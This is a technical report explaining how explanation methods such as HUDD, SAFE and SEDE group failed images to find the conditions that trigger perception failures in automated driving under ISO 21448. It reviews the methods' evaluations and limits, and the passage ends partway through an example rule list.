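# Explanation methods for finding the conditions that make learned perception fail under ISO 21448

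## What ISO 21448 asks engineers to find, and what an explanation method is

ISO 21448 is the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) of road vehicles. It covers dangerous behavior that occurs without any fault in the vehicle. For example, a camera and its software can work as designed and still fail to detect a person against a low sun. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a dead sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 applies to systems ranging from driver assistance to self-driving, and it expressly includes functions that rely on machine learning.

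ISO (2022) published the first edition of ISO 21448 in June 2022, replacing a provisional specification from 2019, and that edition is still current. Work on a revision started on October 14, 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. ISO's catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* shows that the committee has had a working draft under study since July 3, 2026. Several drafting stages remain before a second edition.

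Explanation methods are techniques for working out why a neural network produced a particular output. Researchers have proposed using them to find the conditions in which a car's perception fails. It is not yet known whether these methods can reveal dangerous conditions that nobody had thought of, or whether they only describe failures that engineers have already recorded.

### From a low sun to a collision

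Engineers who apply the standard trace a chain of causes. Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking drives west on a clear evening. The sun, just above the road, washes out the camera image, so the pedestrian detector misses a man crossing ahead and the car does not brake. This example is realistic. In October 2024, US regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software after crashes in conditions that included sun glare.

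ISO calls the low sun a triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The sun has this effect only if it activates a weakness in the system, called a functional insufficiency. One kind is a performance insufficiency, a technical limit, here perhaps a detector that finds too few people in low-contrast images. The other is an insufficiency of specification, a gap in what the developers wrote down, such as perhaps having no requirement that mentioned the height of the sun. Once the sun activates the weakness, the detector misses a pedestrian. ISO calls such a wrong result from a single component an output insufficiency. The planning software then treats the road as empty and the car keeps its speed, which is the hazardous behaviour. Harm follows if the pedestrian is in the car's path and neither he nor the driver prevents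 the collision.

A perception error does not always lead to harm, because the chain of events between them can stop at any step. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that missing an obstacle for one frame may do no damage, since the car can brake a little harder a moment later, whereas a miss that lasts through the whole approach leaves no room to recover. A radar that detects the same obstacle may also prevent harm. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, describe an unfamiliar sign that orders drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign with the same order, the car still stops. Explanation methods operate on the detector and its inputs, near the start of the chain. They may help to explain an error, but engineers need tests of the whole vehicle to determine whether the error endangers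 anyone.

"Low sun" is also shorthand, because on Czarnecki and Kuwajima's reading the triggering condition for a missed object includes the object itself and whatever else contributed to the miss, such as bad weather or an odd appearance. The colour of the man's coat also changes the image, but it may not have contributed to the failure. ISO therefore reserves "triggering condition" for conditions shown to have an effect. Until that is shown for low sun, it is only a "potential triggering condition".

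Engineers need to identify the right triggering condition because the remedy depends on it. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch note that very different triggering conditions can lead to the same output insufficiency. A second kind of sensor would help if glare hid the man, while more training pictures might help if the detector's training set included no one pushing a tall cart.

### The four areas and the search methods

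ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios a car may meet into four areas, according to whether the developers know of them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023), a doctoral thesis supervised in part at Bosch, sets out the aim for each area. The examples here continue the evening drive.

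| Area | Scenarios | Example | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Overcast noon, and the detector finds the pedestrian | Enlarge it |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Low sun, after testers have traced misses to it | Shrink it by improving or restricting the system |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Low sun, before anyone has noticed the effect | Shrink it by discovery |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An odd situation nobody foresaw, in which the car copes | None of its own; the search for area 3 turns up many such cases |

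*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes two steps for making a dangerous scenario safe under the 2019 specification. Identifying the hazard makes the scenario known, and mitigation then makes it safe. Explanation methods help mainly with identification. Developers have to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3) is acceptable, for instance through a long endurance run without hazardous behaviour, and to keep monitoring the cars in use, but they don't have to find every such scenario. A search method can therefore be useful without finding everything, provided it finds something that the other methods would have missed.

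The other methods are numerous. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, applied the standard to software that plans a car's path, and chose ten methods from ISO's list as relevant to a planner:

- analysis of requirements
- analysis of the operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which designers intend the system), with its use cases and scenarios
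- analysis of boundary values
- analysis of functional dependencies
- analysis of common triggering conditions
- analysis of potential triggering conditions from field experience and lessons learnt
- analysis of the system architecture
- analysis of algorithms and their outputs or decisions
- analysis of external and internal interfaces
- analysis of the actuators' design and limits

Conrad and Schildbach worked through six of these and found several weaknesses. Their planner, for example, had no provision for the lane that German drivers open for ambulances in a traffic jam, and a wrong-way driver could leave it without any feasible path. More unusually, the planner's optimiser could fail to find a path even when one existed, and they knew of no specific condition that would trigger this.

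ISO 21448 also refers to three general safety analysis techniques. Cause tree analysis works back from a hazardous event to its root causes. Failure mode and effects analysis works forward from the failure of one part. System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, looks for unsafe commands in a control system and how they could arise. Adee finds all three inadequate in open traffic. Cause trees treat their basic events as independent, but weather and road surface are not independent; failure mode analysis considers one failure at a time; and STPA depends on what the experts can think of.

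Most items on the list share that dependence. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study of STPA, finds that the standard mainly outlines how to trace known causes to their effects on the vehicle. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) observed that ISO's list of scenario factors is not exhaustive and offers no concrete method for finding novel triggering conditions. In November 2025, Wan (2025) still saw no mature method for identifying triggering conditions systematically, in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*.

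*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates what reasoning from a list yields. The researchers built a database of potential triggering conditions from an annex of the standard and a British taxonomy, running from broad headings such as weather down to light, medium and heavy snow. They then considered how each condition would affect a mobile test robot with four lidars (laser scanners) and an emergency brake. Their predictions are sensible, and an engineer could have made them before the robot existed: heavy snow might cut the lidars' range below the distance to the obstacle, fog might register as an object and set off the brake unnecessarily, and heavy rain might lengthen the stopping distance.

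### Three senses of "unknown"

A scenario can be unknown in several ways, and Adee separates them in his account of the standard.

An unlisted factor is one that nobody has written down. Electric scooters were once an example. Abrecht and colleagues note that many detection datasets contain no electric scooters, so a detector would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian.

An effect is unmeasured when a factor is on the list but nobody knows how it affects this particular system. For example, any reasonable list includes low sun, but the developers may not know whether it makes their detector miss one pedestrian in a thousand or one in five.

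An untested combination joins listed factors that engineers have examined only singly. Adee's example is traffic together with occlusion, where one object hides another.

Unmeasured effects, combinations of conditions and unlisted factors are not equally hard to find. Engineers can measure the effect of low sun, for example, by filming or simulating it and counting the missed detections. Combinations are harder because there are so many of them. Conrad and Schildbach set out to simulate extreme values of road, weather, manoeuvre and vehicle parameters together, found the number of cases intractable and limited themselves to pairs, while Expósito Jiménez and colleagues began with one condition at a time. Only an unlisted factor requires an idea that nobody has had, so finding one is the hardest test of an explanation method. The categories can overlap. "Low sun" may be on the list when the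 actual problem is low sun through a smeared windscreen, which could count as a combination or as an unlisted factor, depending on how finely the list divides conditions.

### Why learned perception makes this harder

Engineers write such lists in human terms. ISO's suggestions, for instance, separate rain, sleet, snowfall, lying snow, hail and fog, which are distinctions that matter to a driver. A neural network receives pixels and has learned how to handle them from examples, without an engineer writing down the rule. Abrecht and colleagues stress that the distribution of pixels reaching a network differs from the domain as people describe it, by weather, road features and traffic participants. They argue that any description of the domain stays coarse and that determining every property that matters is practically impossible.

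A network can therefore have weaknesses that don't match the categories on the list. It might cope with heavy rain but fail on a texture that no driver would notice. The extreme case is the adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead a network, which can make a detector miss a stop sign that a person would read easily. Other weaknesses match human categories that a weather list leaves out. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Li and colleagues that found a bias towards missing pedestrians who are children or have darker skin.

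Engineers also can't count on the network's own output to warn them. In a 2022 experiment, Henriksson and colleagues trained four image classifiers on small everyday photographs and attached three monitors meant to flag unfamiliar inputs. They scored each monitor by how often it ranked an outlier as less familiar than an ordinary photograph, so guessing would score 50%. When the outliers were random noise, the monitors scored between 84% and nearly 100% on three of the classifiers. On the fourth, an older design called VGG16, they scored 6%, 6% and 33%, which means they mostly ranked noise as more familiar than the photographs. A person would not make that mistake. These were small classifiers, far from a modern driving system, but they show that an input easy for a person to judge can be very hard for a network.

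### Attribution, concept analysis and error grouping

Explanation methods look promising here because they start from the network rather than from a list of conditions that might make it fail. Most proposals belong to one of three families or combine them.

Attribution gives each input pixel, or each neuron inside the network, a score for how much it contributed to one output. The scores can be drawn as a heatmap, also called a saliency map. Some techniques cover parts of the picture and record how the output changes. Others, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, trace the output back through the network's layers. On the evening road, a heatmap might show that the bright band around the man's head lowered the pedestrian score, but a person would have to recognise the band as glare. When the network misses a pedestrian, there is no detection to explain, so the analyst has to pick another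 output, such as the low pedestrian score at the spot where the man stood.

Concept analysis searches a network's internal activations for properties that people can name, such as "leg" or "wet road". Usually the analyst collects pictures with and without the property, records the activations they produce and looks for a pattern that distinguishes the two sets. A concept vector is such a pattern expressed as a direction in activation space. If the pattern for "leg" is faint in washed-out images, then washed-out images may be a failure condition worth testing. This approach covers only the properties the analyst thinks to look for. Some variants avoid this limit by extracting recurring patterns without labels, which a person then names where possible.

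Error grouping looks for patterns across many failures. An algorithm represents each failed image as a set of numbers, taken for instance from its heatmap or the network's activations, and groups similar images. A person then checks what the images in each group have in common. For example, a white patch near the horizon in forty missed detections would suggest glare. Researchers call a group a root-cause cluster if its members seem to share a cause. An error slice is a subset of the data that they can describe and on which the model fails more often than elsewhere. A group may not reflect a shared cause, since the algorithm may have put its images together only because they show the same street.

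### The case for explanations, and a first doubt

In a systematic review of explainable AI for driving, Kuznietsov and colleagues conclude that explanations are an essential tool for safe and trustworthy automated driving. Deep networks are opaque, which makes their problems harder to identify, and at the time of the review the safety standards gave no specific guidance for designing AI functions. Explanations would let developers inspect and debug a model and let regulators audit it. The review sorts their uses into five categories: interpretable design, interpretable surrogate models (simpler stand-ins for the network), interpretable monitoring, auxiliary explanations and interpretable validation. The search for triggering conditions fits best under validation. The committee behind ISO 21448 was also aware of interpretability research, since the standard's bibliography includes three works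 on it, one of them about networks that reach right answers for wrong reasons.

The gap in guidance has since narrowed, because ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles, now complements ISO 21448. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) use the two together to study a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Their cause tree traces the feature's wrongful activation to a latent learning problem in the perception software. An engineer would still have to find out which road scenes trigger the problem, and an explanation might help with that.

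The case for these methods is most convincing for debugging, though, which starts from a known failure. A heatmap needs an image, and an error group needs many failed images, so most of these methods start from failures that someone has already observed. If no camera has recorded a scooter rider against a low sun, a heatmap cannot produce that image.

This doubt applies to only part of area 3. A test fleet may have recorded hundreds of missed pedestrians without anyone knowing what the failures have in common. Explaining those images might lead an engineer to a factor that is on no list, even though each failure was already recorded. Analysts can also explain correct detections, and may discover that a network relies on the wrong cue before this causes a failure. Either way, they have found a potential triggering condition. To establish it, they have to change that one factor, hold the rest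 of the scene fixed, and see whether the detector starts to miss pedestrians.

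## Grouping failed images by what the network relied on

An engineer with several thousand failed images could draw a heatmap for each one and look for patterns, but this takes a long time, and a pattern that occurs in only ten of the images is easy to overlook. Researchers in Luxembourg and Ottawa built a tool called HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, or deep neural networks) to automate this search. It groups failed images in which similar neurons contributed to the wrong output.

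Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues developed the method in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020), working with IEE, a supplier of sensors for car interiors. They had in mind the 2019 specification that preceded ISO 21448. That specification allows accuracy targets but states that meeting them is not enough. In one of their examples, a simulator varied the angle of a driver's head evenly, so only a few images showed the head turned all the way to one side, with one eye barely visible. A gaze detector could fail on nearly all of these images and still have high average accuracy.

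### Relevance inside the network

HUDD starts from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The network first processes the image as usual while the software records how strongly each neuron responds. The software then takes the score of the class that the network chose and passes it back down, layer by layer. At each step it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. For a simple layer the rule is:

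Rᵢ = Σₖ ( aᵢ wᵢₖ⁺ / Σⱼ aⱼ wⱼₖ⁺ ) × Rₖ

Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k in the upper layer, and Rᵢ is the relevance that neuron i in the lower layer receives. aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢₖ⁺ is the weight of its connection to k, with negative weights set to zero. The denominator adds up the contributions of all the neurons that feed k, so their shares sum to one.

Suppose three neurons feed the output "looking top left". Their activations are 3, 1 and 2, and their weights are 2, 4 and −1, so the score is 6 + 4 − 2 = 8. This score is split in proportion to the positive contributions, 6 and 4, so the first neuron receives six tenths of it, which is 4.8, and the second receives 3.2. The third receives nothing, although it lowered the score. This would be a drawback for a missed pedestrian, where the analyst wants to know what lowered the "pedestrian" score.

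The procedure yields an ordinary heatmap when it is carried down to the pixels. In one example from Fahmy and colleagues, most of the relevance for a gaze direction falls on the pupil and part of the eyelid. HUDD instead uses the heatmaps of the network's internal layers, which have one relevance score per neuron. The researchers preferred these because internal layers tend to leave out details such as the background. These heatmaps are large. In AlexNet, the 2012 design that most of their networks follow, the eighth layer alone has 169 × 256 = 43,264 scores per image.

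### From distances to clusters

HUDD rescales the scores in each layer to run from 0 to 1 and then measures how far apart every two failed images are. For heatmaps A and B the Euclidean distance is:

d(A, B) = √ Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)²

Take three images whose heatmaps have only four scores each, one for each quarter of the picture:

- A = (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0)
- B = (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0)
- C = (0, 0, 0.1, 0.9)

The distance between A and B is √(0.01 + 0.01), about 0.14. The distance between A and C is √(0.81 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81), about 1.28. HUDD would group A with B and leave C out.

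HUDD groups the images by hierarchical clustering. Every image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. It stops where allowing more clusters would barely make them tighter. HUDD does this separately for every layer of the network. It then averages the distances inside each layer's clusters, giving large clusters more weight and adjusting for the number of clusters, and keeps the layer with the lowest result. The computation took between 40 minutes and 14 hours per network. For the gaze detector's 5,371 failures, it involved more than 14 million pairs of images at each layer.

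The engineer must still identify the cause of the failures in each cluster by looking at perhaps five images and deciding what they share. HUDD also animates each cluster, showing about 100 images a minute. For the gaze detector, two clusters contained eyes with a barely visible pupil, and two others contained gaze angles close to the boundary between two classes. A fifth contained eyes looking straight ahead. The developers had defined eight gaze directions around the edge and none for the middle, so none of the network's classes was correct for these images.

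In *HUDD*, Fahmy, Pastore and Briand (2022) sort such findings into four kinds: borderline cases, gaps in the training set, gaps in the class definitions, and simulator flaws. They need different responses under ISO 21448. A gap in the class definitions, such as a missing class, is an insufficiency of specification, which more training images would not fix. A gap in the training set leads to a performance insufficiency, and retraining may help. Failures caused by a simulator flaw, such as an eye in an anatomically impossible position, are not evidence about conditions on the road.

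### HUDD's first evaluation

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks in 2020. Four detected gaze, drowsiness, head pose or facial landmarks in simulated faces. The other two used photographs, one to recognise traffic signs and the other to detect whether a person wears glasses. The table assumes that an engineer inspects five images per cluster. The last three columns give each network's accuracy before retraining, after retraining on images selected by HUDD, and after retraining on images selected by the better of two simpler methods.

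| Network | Failed images | Clusters | Share to inspect | Clusters matching a listed cause | Before | HUDD | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% | 87% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| Drowsiness | 506 | 14 | 13.8% | 57% | 88.0% | 94.4% | 92.3% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% | 88% | 44.1% | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| Landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% | Not tested | 45.0% | 75.2% | 73.8% |
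| Glasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4% | Not tested | 84.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% | Not tested | 81.7% | 93.0% | 92.7% |

HUDD reduces the number of images to look at. Retraining produced gains of up to 30 percentage points, but most of them came from having more images. With the same number of newly labelled images, the simpler methods came within 0.3 to 2.1 points of HUDD on every network.

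Checking whether a cluster has a single cause is harder. A simulator generated the faces, so the researchers knew the settings for each image, such as head angle and lamp brightness. They calculated how much lower each setting's variance was within a cluster than across all failures. If the gaze angle had a variance of 100 across all failures and 10 within a cluster, the reduction would be 90%. Every gaze and head-pose cluster had at least one setting with a reduction of at least 50%, as did 96% of the landmark clusters and 57% of the drowsiness clusters. This test is lenient, especially for landmarks, because the researchers checked 54 settings and a small cluster could pass on one of them by chance.

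The researchers also listed values likely to cause errors, such as a gaze angle on a class boundary or a head turned fully to one side. A cluster matched the list if one of these settings varied little within the cluster and averaged close to a listed value. Between 57% and 88% of the clusters matched. This test measures how well HUDD finds causes that the researchers had already thought of.

The clusters that failed the test are more relevant to finding unknown conditions. Two head-pose clusters matched nothing on the list, and the researchers saw that their images showed white teeth, which appeared in none of the training images. They suggest that the teeth caused the network's errors because they stand out in a grey picture. Some of the unmatched drowsiness clusters contained narrow, almond-shaped eyes, which the simulator had no setting for. A drowsiness monitor that fails for people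 with narrow eyes would be a serious problem.

These are unlisted factors in the sense of the previous section, and the researchers noticed them through the grouping. They remain potential triggering conditions. All the head-pose test images showed the same simulated face, so the teeth may have been incidental. The evaluation did not include an intervention that could settle this, such as closing the mouth in the simulator.

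### Grouping without the network

According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, HUDD identified all the distinct root causes of the errors. The same group later reported a less favourable result in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 71% of the listed error-prone values for gaze had their own HUDD cluster, as did 50% for drowsiness and 60% for head pose.

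The group also saw practical problems. LRP requires access to the network's internals and a suitable formula for each type of layer, but carmakers often buy finished networks that they can't modify. Also, only a small proportion of the neurons in a layer may matter for a given error. The Euclidean distance then includes thousands of tiny, meaningless differences in the other neurons, which can blur the clusters.

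Their alternative, SAFE, analyses the failed images without using the tested network. It passes each image through a copy of the image classifier VGG16 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and takes 512 numbers from one of the later layers as a general description of the image. It compresses these to 256 numbers and groups the images with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions. Images with enough close neighbours form clusters, which can have any shape, and isolated images count as noise.

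SAFE covered more of the listed values than HUDD. Its median coverage over ten training runs was 92% for gaze, 64% for drowsiness and 80% for head pose. In the median run, SAFE also found a plausible cause for all of its drowsiness clusters, while HUDD found one for 57% of its clusters. The two methods were nearly level on that measure for gaze and head pose.

Attaoui and colleagues then tested whether people could identify the causes by showing clusters from SAFE to 19 doctoral students. The students answered correctly 89% of the time with five images, 84% with ten and 74% with fifteen. Accuracy perhaps fell because larger samples contained more images that didn't fit, though with so few participants the differences were not statistically significant. The students chose from a list that included the right description and "none of the above". Recognising "the face is turned to the left" in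 such a list is much easier than coming up with "the teeth are showing". So the study supports inspecting five images per cluster, but it doesn't show that an engineer would recognise an unfamiliar cause.

### The comparison of 99 pipelines

HUDD and SAFE differ in several ways, so a direct comparison can't show which difference matters. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) split the two methods into components and recombined these into 99 pipelines. Each pipeline turns images into numbers, sometimes compresses them, and then groups the images.

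For the first step, the researchers had eleven options. Eight were pretrained image networks, covering four designs, each used both as downloaded and after further training on the task's images. Two were heatmaps, one from the internal layer that HUDD selects and one at pixel level. The last was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. They then compressed the output with PCA (which keeps the directions in which the data vary most), with UMAP (which tries to keep similar images close together), or not at all. To group the images, they used DBSCAN, its variant HDBSCAN, or K-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of a set number of centres. They had dropped HUDD's own hierarchical clustering after it did poorly in a preliminary head-pose trial, so the comparison tests HUDD's heatmaps with other clustering algorithms rather than HUDD as published.

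The six networks detected gaze, drowsiness, head pose, children left alone on a rear seat, the steering angle for a road scene, and the positions of other cars. To know the true causes, the researchers created the failures themselves. They took images that a network handled correctly and altered them until it failed. All six networks received the same four alterations:

- noise, in the form of random disturbances of colour and brightness
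- blur
- darkness, with brightness cut to 0.3 of the original
- scaling, which shrinks the picture inside a black border

The head-pose network also received images of faces with a mask, sunglasses, ordinary glasses or a hand in front. For the rear-seat network, the researchers added an unfamiliar object, such as a washing machine or a handbag. In total, there were nine kinds of cause and 29 combinations of cause and network.

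Each pipeline received two scores, purity and coverage. A cluster's purity is the share of its images that have its most common injected cause. If 18 of 20 images in a cluster are dark, and no other cause is more common, its purity is 90%. The pipeline's purity score is the average over its clusters. Coverage is the share of injected causes for which at least one cluster reaches 90% purity.

Pretrained networks used as downloaded gave the purest clusters, with a median purity of 80% across pipelines. Pipelines that used heatmaps or autoencoders had a reported median of 65%, but their averages in the paper's appendix come to about 52%, so the gap may be wider than reported in the main text. Further training the pretrained networks on ordinary images without the injected causes made the clusters much less pure, apparently because the networks lost features that would have distinguished, for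 example, a noisy image from a clean one.

The researchers recommend a pipeline that combines VGG16, UMAP and DBSCAN. It reached 94.3% purity and 96.7% coverage, isolating 28 of the 29 causes, but it split them across 174 clusters, about six for every cause it found. K-means with VGG16 and no compression produced only 19 clusters, but these covered just 17 causes.

The next table keeps UMAP and DBSCAN fixed and changes only the description of the images. Each cell gives purity, then coverage.

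| Network | Injected causes | HUDD's heatmaps | VGG16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4 | 70%, 100% | 99%, 100% |
| Drowsiness | 4 | 59%, 50% | 93%, 100% |
| Head pose | 8 | 68%, 75% | 100%, 100% |
| Rear seat | 5 | 59%, 60% | 80%, 80% |
| Steering angle | 4 | 69%, 75% | 98%, 100% |
| Car position | 4 | 54%, 100% | 97%, 100% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. A summary table in the main text lists the heatmap pipeline's purity on injected causes as 99% for gaze, drowsiness and head pose, but the appendix figures imply about 65%, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two. If the higher figure were right, the choice of clustering algorithm would explain most of HUDD's weakness. The appendix seems more reliable because it fits the paper's general conclusion that heatmaps did worse.

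### Causes that affect every pixel

Attaoui and colleagues think heatmaps work poorly for causes that affect the whole image. Darkness, for example, has no location for a heatmap to mark. Their example is two blurred faces, one with a shadow on the mouth and one with a shadow on the eyes. The network may rely on different regions in each, so the heatmaps differ and the faces end up in different clusters, even though blur caused both errors. Adebayo and colleagues also found heatmaps of little use when the hidden cue was a blurred background.

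For road perception, this would make heatmap clusters better suited to some triggering conditions than to others. A van that hides a pedestrian's legs changes one part of the scene, so the heatmaps of several such failures might well resemble each other. Darkness changes every pixel, and fog changes most of them. The heatmaps of two failures in fog might centre on different objects, such as a signpost and a parked car, so clustering might not group them. Low sun is a bright spot in one place, but its light can also scatter in the lens and wash out the entire picture. An engineer who relied on heatmap clusters might therefore find the pedestrians behind vans and overlook the evening glare. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment included neither fog nor glare.

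The diagnosis is plausible, but the results support it only in part. All four causes injected into the gaze network affect the whole image, yet heatmaps still gave each of them at least one nearly pure cluster. The same holds for car position. Heatmaps can evidently isolate some of the dark or blurred images, but they scatter the rest among mixed clusters. Heatmaps also did not do noticeably better on head pose, where half of the causes were local, such as masks and hands. This is weak evidence against the diagnosis, because eight causes are harder to separate than four. Scores for each cause would help settle the question, but the paper reports scores only for each network.

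The choice of causes also put heatmaps at a disadvantage. Of the 29 combinations, 24 involved noise, blur, darkness or scaling. A test with mostly occlusions and odd-looking objects might have produced a smaller gap.

### Rare causes and failures that nobody injected

In the main comparison, every cause had the same number of images. Real failures are less evenly spread, and the dangerous conditions engineers have not yet noticed are likely to be rare. Attaoui and colleagues therefore built 60 more sets of failures in which the share of each cause varied at random, and called a cause infrequent if it made up less than 18% of a set.

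For the recommended pipeline, average purity fell from 100% for frequent causes to 94% for infrequent ones, and coverage fell from 100% to 85%. Other pipelines declined more, with coverage falling from 77% to 34% for one that combined another pretrained network, ResNet-50, with UMAP and K-means. No pipeline did well when a cause accounted for less than 5% of the failures. DBSCAN discards images that have too few neighbours or attaches them to another cluster, and K-means spreads them across other clusters.

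The number of images a cause produces may matter more than its share of the set. Some of the sets were tiny. One for the drowsiness network held 46 images, so a cause with a 5% share would have had two or three. A fleet that had recorded 10,000 missed pedestrians would have 300 images of a cause with a 3% share, enough to form a dense region if they looked alike. The experiment didn't test sets that large, but it does suggest that grouping is of little use for a condition that a fleet has encountered only twice.

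The researchers also ran the pipelines on failures they had not injected, using the original test images for gaze, drowsiness and head pose. The recommended pipeline again did well, with a cluster for every known cause and 87% purity. Heatmaps did better than on the injected failures, and HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN had the highest purity, 92%, with 91% coverage. This fits the idea that heatmaps are better at local causes, since most of these failures concerned the position of a pupil, an eyelid or a head. The coverage figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because a cluster now counted as covering its most common cause even if that cause made up less than 90% of it.

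These causes of failure were not injected, but scoring the clusters again required a list of known causes, which the researchers took from simulator settings they expected to be difficult. They left out failed images that matched nothing on the list. Judging by the counts in their papers, that removed about 8% of the gaze failures, 44% of the drowsiness failures and 45% of the head-pose failures. Any unlisted cause would most likely have appeared among those images. Of the 283 drowsiness failures that remained, 279 showed an unrealistic eye, with the pupil above or below the eyelid, because of a flaw in the simulator.

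Such scoring is hard to avoid, because nobody can calculate the coverage of unknown causes. The high percentages therefore measure how well a pipeline recovers known causes. The evidence that pipelines discover unknown ones consists of a few observations, such as the teeth and the almond-shaped eyes.

### From the cabin to the road

Four of the six networks in the comparison process images of the inside of a car. The other two process real road images, and on these the recommended pipeline had at least 97% purity, after rounding, and full coverage. These results are encouraging, but the road tests were narrow because they covered only noise, blur, darkness and scaling. The researchers attribute noise to causes such as a defective camera, and scaling to a misconfigured one, so both look more like faults covered by ISO 26262 than triggering conditions under ISO 21448. That leaves darkness and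 blur as possible triggering conditions. No road image had an occluded pedestrian, a low sun or an unusual vehicle.

The injected causes, such as a blur with a radius of 30 pixels or a thick black border, are also obvious to any viewer, and they make the altered images look very similar to each other. In the field, engineers would more often face a slight loss of contrast, or a smear on the windscreen that matters only when the sun is low. Purity would probably not stay above 90% for those.

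Neither road test includes missed pedestrians, the central case for emergency braking. For the car-position network, the researchers counted a failure only when the network reported a car more than 10 pixels from any true position, so an image in which it overlooked a car would not have counted. SAFE could group images with missed pedestrians, since it needs only the pictures. HUDD works by tracing back from an output, so someone would have to choose which output to use.

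Heatmap distances are also less suited to road scenes, because the formula compares two heatmaps position by position. This works for a cropped picture of an eye, where the pupil is always in roughly the same place, but a pedestrian can be anywhere in a road scene. In the example with four quarters, heatmaps A and C could come from the same kind of failure, with the man on the left in one picture and on the right in the other, and HUDD would still compute a large distance between them. Cropping each image around the pedestrian would help, provided the engineers know where the detector should have found him.

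Pretrained features have a different weakness, which the experiments could not reveal. They describe what an image looks like and contain no information about the tested network. This did no harm in the comparison because the researchers had altered images that the network previously handled correctly, so the alterations must have caused the failures. In images from a fleet, the features that group the failures may not be what caused them. For example, forty images of missed pedestrians might be grouped together because they show a wet street at dusk, and an engineer might well blame the dusk and rain even if the detector missed the pedestrians because umbrellas partly hid them.

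Engineers can check a cluster by counting successes as well as failures and comparing miss rates across conditions. If the detector misses one pedestrian in ten at dusk and one in a hundred at noon, dusk is worth testing with an intervention. If the two rates are equal, the cluster probably reflects only how often the fleet drives at dusk. HUDD and SAFE cluster only failures, so engineers have to make this comparison separately. Engineers also still have to put the condition into words, a step that the same group later tried to automate with SEDE, which uses a simulator to describe clusters.

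## Turning groups of failures into readable conditions with a simulator

An engineer who looks through a HUDD cluster may notice that every driver has turned their head but miss that the light also comes from above. SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs) instead produces a written condition. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the intended output with a gaze detector that fails when the driver's head is turned more than 60 degrees to one side and the angle of the light is above 45 degrees. Testers can reproduce a condition with such thresholds and estimate how often it occurs.

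The thresholds come from a simulator. IEE, the supplier that works with the group, first trains its networks on simulated faces, then adjusts them with real photographs and tests them on other photographs. Every simulated face has exact values for settings such as head angle and lamp position, which most photographs lack. SEDE therefore searches for simulated images that resemble the photographs on which the network failed, and derives a rule from the settings of those simulated images.

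### From photographs to a rule

SEDE starts from HUDD's clusters of failed photographs. In each cluster it finds the medoid, which is the photograph with the smallest average heatmap distance to the others. The cluster's radius is the distance from the medoid to the farthest member. A simulated image i belongs to the cluster if:

d(i, medoid) / radius ≤ 1

Here d is the distance between two heatmaps, as in HUDD. If the image is 0.06 from the medoid and the cluster's radius is 0.10, the ratio is 0.6 and the image belongs to the cluster.

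A genetic algorithm called PaiR then searches for settings that produce such images. It starts with 25 random combinations of settings, mixes and alters them, renders the new images, runs them through the tested network and keeps the better ones. At first, these are the images closer to the medoid. Once all 25 images belong to the cluster, they are the images whose settings differ more from those of their nearest neighbour, so the final set of simulated members is varied.

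Images are in the cluster because their heatmaps are similar, so the network may still handle some of these 25 images correctly. For each of the 25, a second search looks for a similar image in the cluster on which the network fails. For each failing image, a third search looks for the most similar image that the network gets right, inside or outside the cluster.

Finally, a rule-learning algorithm called PART receives the settings of the failing and passing images. It builds a small decision tree, turns the branch that covers the most images into a rule, removes those images and repeats the process with the rest. One of the paper's examples for head pose has five rules, which apply in order:

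1. If the head is turned more than 50.34°, the network fails.
2. Otherwise, if it is turned less than 13.34°, the network is correct.
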